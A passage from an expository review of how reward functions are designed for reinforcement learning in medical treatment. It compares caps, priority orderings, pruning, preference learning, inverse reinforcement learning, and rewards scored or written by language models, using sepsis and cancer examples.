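Y beats X because they tie on survival and Y has fewer side effects. Z beats Y for the same reason, but X beats Z because its survival is 1.6 points higher. Comparing every treatment with the one that has the highest survival removes this cycle. X has the highest survival, and Y is within 1 point of it but Z isn't, so the program chooses Y because it has fewer side effects than X.

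Some outcomes have a natural threshold that creates ties between treatments. In a cancer example in the same 2022 paper, the first priority is to keep the white blood cell count above five. All treatments that do this are equally good on the first priority, so the choice among them often depends on tumour size. Both the order of priorities and the threshold are value judgments. A patient who would accept a slightly lower count for a much smaller tumour has no way to express that preference.

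### Why a cap differs from a large penalty

Researchers can also set a limit on one outcome and maximise another, for example by looking for the highest cure rate among policies that cause severe toxicity in no more than 20% of patients. Zhao notes that methods for constrained decision problems usually limit an expected value, or average.

In this invented example, the same drug works in two groups of patients. The high dose cures far more people in the second group, and everything else is the same:

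| Dose | Severe toxicity | Cured, first group | Cured, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| High | 30% | 35% | 60% |

If everyone in a group gets the same dose, a cap of 20% leads to the medium dose in both groups. A penalty can match this in the first group. If a case of severe toxicity cancels out half a cure, the low, medium and high doses score 17.5, 22.5 and 20 per 100 patients. But no penalty makes the medium dose best in the second group. With the same penalty, the high dose scores 45 there, well above the others. A penalty above 1.6 cures would rule out the high dose, but the program would then choose the low dose in both groups.

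A cap on toxicity applies however large the benefit, whereas a large enough benefit can outweigh any penalty. But differences in toxicity below the cap don't affect which treatment is chosen. With a 20% cap, a dose with 30.1% cures and 19.9% toxicity would be chosen over one with 30% cures and 5% toxicity, which few patients would want. Adding a small penalty for toxicity would prevent this, but someone would then have to decide how much extra toxicity a given increase in cures is worth.

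Many algorithms for constrained learning use a penalty internally, raising or lowering it until the toxicity rate meets the limit. The people running the program choose the limit, and the size of the penalty depends on the data, so it can differ between hospitals.

The designer of a cap must also specify whose risk it limits and over what period. In the first group, giving the high dose to a random third of patients and the medium dose to the rest produces an average toxicity rate of exactly 20%. This cures more people than the medium dose alone, so a program with a 20% cap on the average would choose it, even though a third of the patients face a 30% risk. A monthly limit of 5% allows about 26% of patients to have severe toxicity over six months, which is more than a 20% cap over the same period would allow.

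Zhao warns that limits on averages may not be enough when a violation is rare but severe. He suggests that clinical programs may also need limits on individual actions, and clinicians with the authority to intervene. If a patient is allergic to a drug, for example, the program should remove that drug from the options instead of counting the reaction towards a toxicity budget.

### Where the cap comes from

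An algorithm can't determine whether 20% is the right limit. Niraula and colleagues relaxed their complication limit for liver cancer when their radiotherapy program couldn't meet it. This problem is common with caps. If no available treatment meets the limit, someone has to relax it or stop treating, and how far to relax it is a judgment about how much toxicity is acceptable.

A better way to choose a cap is to train policies at several limits and compare the outcomes. In the example, raising the cap from 20% to 30% and switching everyone to the high dose adds 15 cases of severe toxicity per 100 patients, with 5 more cures in the first group and 30 more in the second. A clinician could reasonably keep the 20% limit for the first group and raise it for the second. But choosing the cap this way means weighing toxicity against cures, so for these patients a cap has no advantage over asking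 directly for the exchange rate between the two.

A cap suits a patient who has a real limit, like the one in the theory section who wanted the best chance of cure within a fixed risk of death. It also suits legal or ethical rules that shouldn't depend on how well a drug works. Even then, the estimate needs a safety margin. If 18 of 100 patients have severe toxicity, the standard error is nearly 4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be above 20%.

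### Biomarkers to remove treatments, mortality to choose

Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023), in *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, try to learn from sepsis patients' organ failure scores and lactate without letting these measurements influence the final choice directly. Their method has two phases:

1. The program learns a separate long-run value for each reward, including mortality. It then draws many random sets of weights, picks a treatment under each one, and removes the treatments it never picked.
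2. A second program learns from mortality alone, choosing only from the treatments that are left.

The first phase aims to remove treatments that would be a bad choice under any weights. For each set of weights, a treatment is picked partly at random, with better treatments more likely to be picked. Raising a setting called β strengthens this preference, so more treatments are removed. Shirali and colleagues draw at least three times as many sets of weights as there are treatments, or at least 75 for the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. With 75 draws, a treatment that has a 1% chance of being picked each time is picked at least once, and so stays on the list, only about half the time.

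The first test of the pruning method used a simple sepsis simulator that rewards discharge with +100 and death with −100. The final outcome of 90% of patients was hidden to imitate the gaps in real records. With ordinary Q-learning, raising the weight on vital signs from 0.1 to 1 lowered the average return from 2 to −8, which was worse than leaving the vital signs out. Pruning gave steadier results across weights and performed about as well as ordinary Q-learning with the best weight. This is an advantage with real records, where nobody knows which weight is best.

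The hospital data came from 20,912 intensive care stays in MIMIC-III, with 4,917 deaths within 90 days. The rewards were ±100 for 90-day survival or death, plus the changes in SOFA and in lactate over one step and over two. The researchers compared their method with conservative Q-learning, which Rhee also used for stroke, and with batch-constrained Q-learning, which only allows treatments that doctors choose often enough:

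| Policy | Estimated return | Mortality gap | Same treatment as doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 51.9 | – | – |
| Conservative Q-learning, best return | 35 ± 21 | 23.6 ± 1.0 | 18.6% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, best return | 51 ± 22 | 14.8 ± 1.1 | 42.8% |
| Pruning, β = 20 | 32 ± 12 | 24.5 ± 0.9 | 11.3% |
| Pruning, β = 40 | 41 ± 15 | 25.2 ± 0.6 | 15.6% |
| Pruning, β = 160 | 66 ± 19 | 24.2 ± 1.1 | 22.1% |

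Shirali and colleagues conclude that pruning learned better policies than the other methods, but the returns alone can't support this. The strictest pruning's return was 14 points above the doctors', but its standard error over ten training runs was 19 points, which corresponds to nearly 10 percentage points of survival. Its return was 31 points above that of conservative Q-learning, which is only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference. The researchers estimated these returns with weighted importance sampling and acknowledge that method's weaknesses.

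The second measure, the mortality gap, was the death rate in the quarter of recorded treatment steps that the program valued lowest minus the rate in the quarter it valued highest, in percentage points. A large gap shows that the program's values distinguish patients who are likely to die from those who are not. It doesn't show that the values identify which treatment would help, because a program that only detected severe illness would also produce a large gap. Pruning and conservative Q-learning did about equally well on this measure.

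The results for the pruning step itself are more informative:

| β | Treatments left, out of 25 | Doctors' actual choice still available |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.7 | 94.7% |
| 40 | 11.6 | 83.3% |
| 160 | 4.1 | 49.4% |

The program mostly removed extreme doses and odd combinations, such as a lot of vasopressor with very little fluid. Random removal would have kept the doctors' choice only 16% of the time at β = 160, so the pruning isn't arbitrary. But for the policy with the best estimated return, the program had removed half of the doctors' actual choices before optimising for survival.

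The second phase can't bring back a treatment that the first phase removed, so the method could exclude a drug that improves survival but raises the SOFA score. The risk depends on the range of weights. In the simulated tests, the random weights were on average ten times larger for each intermediate reward than for the final outcome. With the same settings and the printed reward sizes, a death in the hospital program would on average have counted as much as only 20 one-point improvements in the one-step SOFA reward, compared with 240 in the formula by Raghu and colleagues. Researchers using the method don't have to commit to one set of weights, but they still have to choose which weights are plausible.

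### Separate values for death and recovery

Shirali and colleagues compare their first phase with *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021). The 2021 method looks for dead ends, which are states from which no treatment leads to survival, and for the treatments that lead to them. It learns separate values for death and recovery, so the two don't have to be measured on the same scale.

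If one reward function gives −1 for a death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting, a treatment's value is the negative of the lowest achievable risk of death after it. A value of −0.9 means that 90% of patients will die even with the best care afterwards. If another reward function gives +1 for recovery and 0 for everything else, the value is the highest achievable chance of recovery, which in this case is 10%.

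When every patient either dies or recovers, the true lowest risk of death is 100% minus the true best chance of recovery. Learning both is still useful because estimates contain errors. If the first program estimates the lowest risk of death at 90% and the second estimates the best chance of recovery at 60%, at least one of them is wrong. A hospital could flag a treatment only when both estimates look bad.

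A warning of this kind is a more modest claim than a recommendation, since the program doesn't have to identify the best dose. Its designers still have to choose the level of confidence that triggers a warning. A threshold of 95% would miss many dangerous treatments, while one of 60% would produce more false alarms and discourage doctors from using risky treatments that are a patient's best chance.

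Records can also make a state look hopeless when it isn't. If doctors usually withdraw treatment from patients in a certain state, nearly all of those patients die, and the program may wrongly flag the state as one where no treatment can prevent death. Doctors who believed the warning would withdraw treatment even more often, and the next set of records would seem to confirm it. The method also gives every recovery the same value, as the survival rewards for sepsis do.

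### What each method leaves to the clinician

| Method | What people set in advance | What the program produces | What clinician and patient decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight at once (Lizotte and colleagues) | Outcomes and their scales | Range of weights for each treatment | The weight |
| Sets for competing outcomes (Laber and colleagues) | Smallest difference that matters on each outcome | One treatment or several | The trade-off, if several remain |
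| Near-equivalent treatments (Tang and colleagues) | Main outcome and margin | Treatments close to the best | Anything the reward leaves out |
| Priority ordering | Order of outcomes and tolerance | One treatment | Whether to follow it |
| Cap | Limit, period and whose risk it covers | One treatment | Whether to follow it |
| Pruning (Shirali and colleagues) | Main outcome, plausible weights and strictness | One treatment | Whether to follow it |
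| Death and recovery values (Fatemi and colleagues) | Certainty needed for a warning | Treatments to avoid | Which other treatment to give |

For a decision like the first drug for schizophrenia, the method by Lizotte and colleagues is the most useful of these. The patient can usually take part, there is time to talk, and a doctor can explain an exchange rate between symptoms and weight gain. The method is a poor fit for sepsis, where the program makes a new recommendation every four hours and the patient may be unconscious. Staff can more easily use a warning about dangerous treatments or a short list of nearly equivalent ones.

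Leaving a choice to people also makes the policy harder to evaluate. Zhao points out that clinicians may accept, change, delay or ignore a recommendation, so the treatment patients receive depends on both the program and the clinician. When the program offers two treatments, the death rate depends on which one is chosen. If clinicians nearly always choose the first drug listed, the order of the list becomes part of the policy, and researchers would have to test it too.

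## Methods that learn the weights from people or records

Many patients could choose between two treatments but couldn't say how many points to deduct for a side effect. Several methods estimate the reward function from such choices, or from decisions that doctors have already made. Researchers then don't have to pick a number such as −60 by hand, but they still have to decide whose choices to use and how to turn them into points.

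### How comparisons become numbers

In *preference learning*, someone looks at two courses of treatment and picks the better one. After many such comparisons, the program looks for a reward function that gives the preferred courses higher returns. A common choice is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which turns the returns of two courses, A and B, into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

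If A has a return of 2 and B a return of 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The program uses the same formula to estimate the gap between the returns from people's choices. If 73 of 100 clinicians choose A, the best-fitting gap is about 1 point, and if 90 choose A, it is about 2.2 points.

Simple comparisons may show only how people rank the outcomes. If everyone on a panel prefers a cure to living with the cancer, and living with the cancer to death, scores of +15, 0 and −40 fit their answers, but so do +15, 0 and −60. In the earlier cancer example, the program chooses the aggressive treatment when death is −40 and the mild one when it is −60, so the panel's answers aren't enough to determine which treatment to give.

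Comparisons that involve risk do help show how far apart a person's values for the outcomes are. Someone who prefers the mild treatment (20% cured, 4% dead) to the aggressive one (40% cured, 10% dead) must require more than 3.3 extra cures to accept each extra death. More questions with different odds would narrow the range, much as a standard gamble does.

Inconsistent answers can also determine how far apart the outcomes are in value, if the Bradley-Terry model is right. Suppose 73% of answers favour a cure over living with the cancer, and 98% favour living with the cancer over death. The gaps are then 1.0 and 3.9 points, so a death counts as much as 3.9 cures. The model assumes that people answer less consistently when two outcomes are closer in value, so it treats disagreement between patients as a weak preference that they all share. It gives the same one-point gap when 73% firmly prefer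 A and 27% firmly prefer B as when everyone leans slightly towards A.

If everyone gives the same answer, the best-fitting gap is infinite. The learned gap then depends on how long the program trains and how strongly the method penalizes large values.

### Learning from simulated cancer patients

Xu, Kamra and Liu, in *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to the chemotherapy simulator of Zhao and colleagues, with the same four doses that Fürnkranz and colleagues had allowed. (This is a different Xu from the one who led the medR study.)

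In each round, two programs treat the same simulated patient, and a fixed rule rather than a person picks the better course of treatment. When the goal is survival alone, a course that the patient survives beats one in which the patient dies, and every other pair is a tie. A second version of the rule also compares two courses that the patient survives, and picks the one with the lower sum of final tumour size and toxicity. A neural network then fits the Bradley-Terry model to the results and learns a reward for each combination of patient state and dose. The two programs adjust their policies to earn more of this reward, and the cycle repeats.

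The table shows averages over ten training runs, with the standard deviation between runs for survival:

| Policy | Survival | Final tumour size plus toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant dose of 0.4 | 19.9% ± 0.6 | 2.22 |
| Hand-written reward from Zhao and colleagues | 18.8% ± 5.8 | 2.28 |
| +1 for survival, −1 for death (better of two programs) | 27.4% ± 3.3 | 1.14 |
| Best weighted sum of survival and side effects | 29.0% ± 3.4 | 0.66 |
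| Learned reward, survival only | 31.5% ± 1.4 | 0.46 |
| Learned reward, survival and side effects | 31.3% ± 1.2 | 0.39 |

The reward in the second row is presumably the formula that scores death at −60. The policy learned from it did no better than a constant dose, although the policy Zhao and colleagues learned with their formula had beaten every constant dose. Xu, Kamra and Liu used a different training algorithm, and the large spread between runs suggests that it learned unreliably from this reward, so the result doesn't show that −60 was a bad choice.

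About 4 more patients in 100 survived with the learned reward for survival than with the ±1 reward. The gap is about 3.6 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. A likely explanation is that the network gives the program feedback every month instead of once at the end. Removing an arbitrary number can't explain the gap, because both rewards express the same goal and, discounting aside, have the same best policy.

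Xu, Kamra and Liu also trained policies with hand-set scores of between 1 and 100 points for survival and death. The scores that worked best differed between three random starts. Since the scores should hardly matter here, this looks more like evidence of unreliable training than of how hard it is to design a reward by hand, which is how Xu, Kamra and Liu interpret it.

The version with side effects better tests whether the method handles trade-offs, but the test is easy in this simulator because lowering the sum of tumour size and toxicity also tends to save lives. When the researchers counted peak toxicity and final tumour size as separate goals, the learned reward again led to the highest survival, but it improved one of these two goals and worsened the other. It also beat the weighted sums, but only 37 combinations were tested, and none gave survival more than eight times the weight of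 tumour size or toxicity.

In a simulation of sepsis, where the program decides when to filter a patient's blood, the learned rewards led to slightly higher survival than a hand-written reward and required 7% to 15% fewer procedures.

### What happens to ties

Xu, Kamra and Liu used a rule that ranked one course above the other in only about 2,000 of 10,000 pairs of simulated cancer courses. When they trained a network on those pairs alone, survival was poor because the network also ranked courses that the rule had treated as ties. Labelling each tie as a 50% preference for either course corrected this and raised survival to above 30%.

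In the Bradley-Terry model, however, a 50% preference means that two courses of treatment have equal returns. This is reasonable if both patients died and only survival counts, but less so if both survived, one with low toxicity and a large tumour and the other with high toxicity and a small tumour. A researcher might call those courses incomparable to avoid deciding how to weigh toxicity against tumour size, but a 50% label trains the network to rate them as equally good. The relative weight of toxicity and tumour size then depends on which pairs the simulator happens to produce.

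The same thing happens to the penalty for death. The rule puts survival ahead of any side effect, but the policy maximises an average return, in which enough small improvements can outweigh a death. In the paper's charts, treatment courses that end in death have returns near zero, and most survivors' returns are much higher. The size of this gap determines how large a reduction in side effects would offset one death, but nobody chose that trade-off and the paper doesn't report it.

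### Inferring the goal from doctors' decisions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses records of treatment instead of comparisons. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

1. Researchers choose the outcomes that might matter, such as death and toxicity.
2. The program guesses a weight for each one and works out the best policy under those weights.
3. It compares this policy with what doctors did.
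4. It adjusts the weights and repeats the comparison until the doctors' decisions look as close to optimal as possible.

In 2019, Yu, Ren and Liu applied the approach to sepsis, and Yu, Liu and Zhao applied it to ventilation and sedation (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*). The seven sepsis rewards of Yu and Huang, described earlier, also used weights inferred from doctors' treatment. Estimated mortality still varied with the measurements the researchers included, so researchers who infer the weights still need to choose the outcomes well.

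Many reward functions fit the same decisions. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every policy equally good. Any positive multiple of a reward function that fits also fits, as does the same function with potential-based shaping added.

Even without these technical cases, a range of exchange rates between cures and deaths usually fits the records. Suppose doctors give the mild cancer treatment to patients for whom the aggressive one offers 3.3 extra cures per extra death, and the aggressive treatment to patients for whom it offers five. If a cure scores 15, any penalty for death between 50 and 75 is consistent with both decisions. The program needs another rule to pick one value, such as preferring the weights that make the doctors' choices outscore the alternatives by the widest margin. That rule is mathematically convenient but isn't based on what patients want.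 Records of patients with ratios between 3.3 and five would narrow the range, but only if doctors treated them consistently.

### Copying doctors' mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that doctors' decisions are close to optimal. Tan and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails because doctors differ in expertise and hospitals follow different protocols.

When doctors are wrong about the facts, a program that learns from their choices can infer the wrong values. Suppose doctors want at least four extra cures for each extra death. In one group of patients, the aggressive treatment produces 20 extra cures and 4 extra deaths per 100 patients, or five cures per death. The doctors overestimate the extra deaths at 6, or 3.3 cures per death, so they give the mild treatment. A program that estimates the true odds from the records will infer that doctors want more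 than five cures per death. It may then withhold the aggressive treatment from other patients to whom the doctors, judging the odds correctly, would have given it.

Clinicians' decisions can also reflect information missing from the records. Nanayakkara cites earlier research suggesting that clinicians give dying sepsis patients vasopressors less often because families have asked them to stop extraordinary measures. If those requests aren't recorded, a program could infer that doctors place little value on saving the sickest patients.

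### Doctors who are only better than chance

In *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* (2017), Luckett, Laber and Kosorok make the weaker assumption that doctors try to choose what is best for each patient and succeed more often than chance. They then estimate the weights and the doctors' success rate together.

The method was applied to patients with bipolar disorder in STEP-BD, a large US study. An antidepressant may relieve depression but can also trigger mania, so the reward gives weight ω to depression and 1 − ω to mania.

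As an invented example, suppose the drug raises the mania score by 2 points in everyone. It lowers the depression score by 4 points in one group of patients and by 1 point in another. It is worth giving to the 4-point group if ω is above 1/3, and to the 1-point group only if ω is above 2/3. Doctors prescribe it to 70% of the 4-point group and 35% of the 1-point group. The doctors' choices match the best treatment for different shares of patients, depending on ω:

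| Weight on depression (ω) | 4-point group | 1-point group |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 30% | 65% |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 70% | 65% |
| Above 2/3 | 70% | 35% |

The doctors do better than chance in both groups only if the weight is between 1/3 and 2/3. The method can work despite many individual mistakes, as long as they aren't all in the same direction. But because of the risk of mania, antidepressants aren't standard treatment for bipolar disorder. If doctors exaggerate that risk, most of their decisions in some groups will be wrong in the same direction, and the method will overestimate how much patients dislike mania.

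Luckett, Laber and Kosorok report that their estimated treatment rule improves on standard care, and that the improvement grows when they let the weights or the doctors' success rate vary between patients. However, they measure each improvement with the estimated weights, so a larger improvement may come from a change in the measure as well as from better treatment. The method still has an advantage over a single hand-set weight because it allows patients to differ in what they want, though it doesn't involve asking them.

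### Preferences from discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a summary of what happened. Tan and colleagues use these summaries to learn a reward for sepsis treatment in a system called CN-PR (Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards). They took 25,370 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV and had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, score each summary from 1 to 5:

- 1: sudden death that might have been avoidable
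- 2: death after a long or irreversible decline
- 3: survival with severe lasting harm, or discharge to a hospice
- 4: survival with partial recovery
- 5: good recovery

Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries. The language model gave the same score as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians agreed with each other 74% of the time. This is good evidence that the model applied the scale much as a clinician would, although it doesn't show that the scale is right.

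The program pairs patients with different scores and fits a modified Bradley-Terry model, in which the patient with the higher score should have the higher return. The return is the sum of rewards that a neural network assigns to each combination of patient state and treatment. The language model also rates each patient's summary from 0 to 1 for how much information it has about sepsis treatment. Each pair is weighted by the difference in scores multiplied by both ratings. For example, a pair scored 5 and 2 with ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 2.16. A pair scored 5 and 4 with ratings of 0.5 each has a weight of 0.25.

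### Comparing CN-PR with a mortality reward

Tan and colleagues trained one policy with the learned reward and another with a reward for survival or death alone, using the same algorithm and settings. They then measured how far doctors' actual doses were from each policy's recommendations, and how patients' outcomes changed as that distance grew. The comparison adjusts for age and several measures of initial illness. These are the changes for each standard deviation of distance:

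| Outcome | CN-PR policy | Mortality-only policy |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of death in hospital | +62% | +65% |
| Days alive without organ support in the first week | −0.84 | −0.62 |
| Hours until shock ends | +7.8 | +5.1 |
| Intravenous fluid per four-hour step | +61 mL | +18 mL |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the CN-PR policy matches the mortality-only policy on survival and is associated with better recovery and less treatment. They describe these as associations, not effects. The pattern also appeared in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, though the difference in days without organ support was smaller there (−0.59 against −0.52) and the confidence intervals overlapped.

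The test favours policies that recommend little treatment. If a policy never gives fluid or vasopressors, the patients whose treatment differs most from it are those who received the most of both, and they are usually the sickest. Such a policy would do very well on the fluid measure. It would probably also do well on organ support and shock, because days on a vasopressor count as organ support and a patient on a vasopressor counts as still in shock. The CN-PR policy does favour minimal treatment in less ill patients. The random policy included as a check did badly, but a policy of no treatment would have been harder to beat.

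The learned reward may also penalize drug use for harm caused by illness. The network's inputs include the doses as well as the patient's condition, so it can learn to associate high doses with bad summaries, even if doctors gave those doses because the patients were already deteriorating. This is another way the confounding discussed earlier can enter a reward.

### The scale in the prompt

Nobody sets a penalty for death in CN-PR, but the instructions to the language model contain much of the same judgment. The training method widens the target gap in returns by the same amount for each extra step on the scale. If the learned returns followed the scores evenly, the difference between a slow death (2) and a partial recovery (4) would count as much as two patients making partial rather than good recoveries. This two-to-one ratio follows from using a five-step scale, which Tan and colleagues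 chose because it gave enough detail without making the scoring unreliable. They also cap extreme rewards and compress the rest into a range from −1 to 1, which changes the gaps again.

The order of the outcomes is also debatable. The instructions give permanent dependence on a ventilator as an example of a score of 3, which is higher than the score for any death, but most of the seriously ill patients in the Philadelphia survey rated relying on a breathing machine as no better than death. The scale also ranks an avoidable death below an inevitable one, which makes sense for judging the quality of care, although the outcome for the patient is the same. The language model scores discharge to a hospice above death, whereas Tan and colleagues' outcome measure for discharge gives both a zero.

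An advantage of CN-PR is its plain-language scale. A patient group could read the scale and object to it, whereas few patients could do that with a weight of −2 on lactate.

### Rewards written by a language model

In medR, Xu and colleagues have a language model write the reward function itself, as computer code. The reward at each hourly step has this form:

reward = γ × (new health score) − (old health score) − (cost of treatment)

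The language model first receives statistics on each measurement in the records and picks the most useful ones. It repeats this selection several times, the measurements picked often enough stay, and clinicians check the result. For sepsis, the final list was SOFA, lactate, base excess (a measure of acidity in the blood), urine output, blood pressure and heart rate. The model then writes 20 candidate reward functions, and a selection program keeps the one with the best balance of three scores. The scores reflect how well a candidate's reward totals track survival and stable SOFA, how recent the measurements were, and how much patients improved for the amount of treatment they received.

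Xu and colleagues describe mortality as a way to judge the reward, separate from the reward. But deaths still influence what the language model writes, because the statistics include each measurement's correlation with death. Deaths also influence which candidate the selection program keeps.

The researchers tested medR on three treatments and compared it with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death. These are the estimated returns when GPT-4 wrote the rewards:

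| Treatment | Patients | Doctors | ±100 reward | medR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 7,501 | −54.5 | −45.3 | −12.4 |
| Ventilation | 2,168 | −56.9 | −31.1 | −19.0 |
| Dialysis | 857 | −87.6 | −35.0 | −34.7 |

For dialysis, the two policies do not meaningfully differ, as both confidence intervals run from about −52 to −17. For sepsis and ventilation, medR scores clearly higher, but the scores come from another reward function, written by a different language model, DeepSeek-R1. Two language models may write similar reward functions, and a policy trained only for survival might not score well on either. The researchers also describe the sepsis result as 77.3% better than the doctors' score. That percentage has no clinical meaning, because adding 100 points to every return would change it to 93% without changing any treatment.

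Xu and colleagues show that patients whose actual treatment earned a higher medR reward died less often. This supports the health score as a measure of how ill patients are, but it can't show that the medR policy would save more of them than the ±100 policy. The paper doesn't estimate how many patients would die under each policy.

### The weights in the code

The paper prints a sample of the sepsis reward, including the numbers that the language model chose. The target heart rate is 85 beats per minute, the target blood pressure is 75 mmHg, and the health score loses half its value every 48 hours to discourage long stays. The highest vasopressor dose subtracts 0.25 points per hour.

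The prompt includes an instruction to balance the components so that none dominates. In the sample, the language model gave a weight of one third each to the patient's physiology, how recent the measurements are and the sparing use of drugs. Moving every measurement from its worst value to its target therefore raises the health score by at most a third of a point. The penalty for eighty minutes on the highest vasopressor dose offsets that gain. The drug penalty also adds up every hour, whereas gains and losses in the health score largely cancel over a patient's course.

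Recovery is worth even less if it takes time. At the start of treatment, perfect physiology 48 hours later is worth about 0.10 points, after the loss of value over time and a discount factor of 0.99 per hour. Two hours on the lowest vasopressor dose cost 0.125. Taken literally, this reward would discourage vasopressors even in many patients who need them. The learning algorithm probably limited the damage, because it allows only treatments that doctors choose often enough. (The printed code also uses a variable that it never defines, so the version that ran must have been slightly different.)

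Xu and colleagues report that medR recommends lower doses than the hand-written rewards do, which they see as more efficient care. It may be, but one would also expect lower doses because the reward penalizes drug use. Nobody asked patients or clinicians whether the penalty was right for an hour of vasopressor. A language model wrote the number after receiving a general instruction about balance, and the researchers kept it based on their selection scores.

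### Deriving the reward from the risk of death

Nanayakkara's survival method, described in the theory section, needs no preferences or prompts because it builds the return from each patient's estimated hourly risk of death. If the risks over the next three hours are 2%, 1% and 1%, the patient's chance of surviving all three hours is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 96%.

When survival and death are the only outcomes, their scores have little effect on the learned policy, so the arbitrary number this method removes is the discount factor.

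The treatment policy now depends on the risk model. Because deaths were rare in the records, Nanayakkara over-represented them when training this model, and took half of the samples for patients who died from the final hour of their lives. Training on so many deaths tends to inflate the estimated risks unless they are corrected afterwards. At the average risk in the records, 0.07% per hour, a patient has a 95% chance of surviving 72 hours, but at 2% per hour the chance is only 23%. Inflated risks therefore act like heavy discounting and favour policies that get patients out of intensive care quickly.

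The learned policy recommended neither fluid nor vasopressors in 60% of hours, while clinicians gave neither in 28%. Nanayakkara suggests relying less on the risk model by using it only for the near future and ordinary reinforcement learning after that.

The method also depends on what counts as survival. Nanayakkara excluded patients who left intensive care alive but died later in the same hospital stay, so every discharge from intensive care in these data counts as a success. A better risk model could include those deaths, but researchers couldn't use it to learn how much survival a patient would give up to avoid severe side effects. Adding toxicity to the objective would therefore again require an exchange rate between survival and side effects.
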